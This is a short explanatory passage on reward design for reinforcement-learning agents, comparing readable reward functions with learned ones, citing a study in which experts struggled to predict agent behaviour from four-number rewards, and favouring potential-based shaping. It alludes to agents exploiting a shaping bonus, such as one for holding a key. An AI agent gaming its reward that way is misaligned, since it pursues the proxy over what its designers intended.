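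Another advantage of readable code is that a person can find and delete a line that gives the agent 0.01 per step for holding a key, whereas a neural network has no such line. But people who can read a reward function may still not be able to predict what an agent will do with it. Experts in Booth and colleagues' study had trouble with this even when the reward function consisted of only four numbers.

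When there is a reliable success signal, such as a sensor on the drawer, the potential form seems like the better default for a learned reward. It needs no extra labels, and label errors slow training instead of changing the agent's goal.
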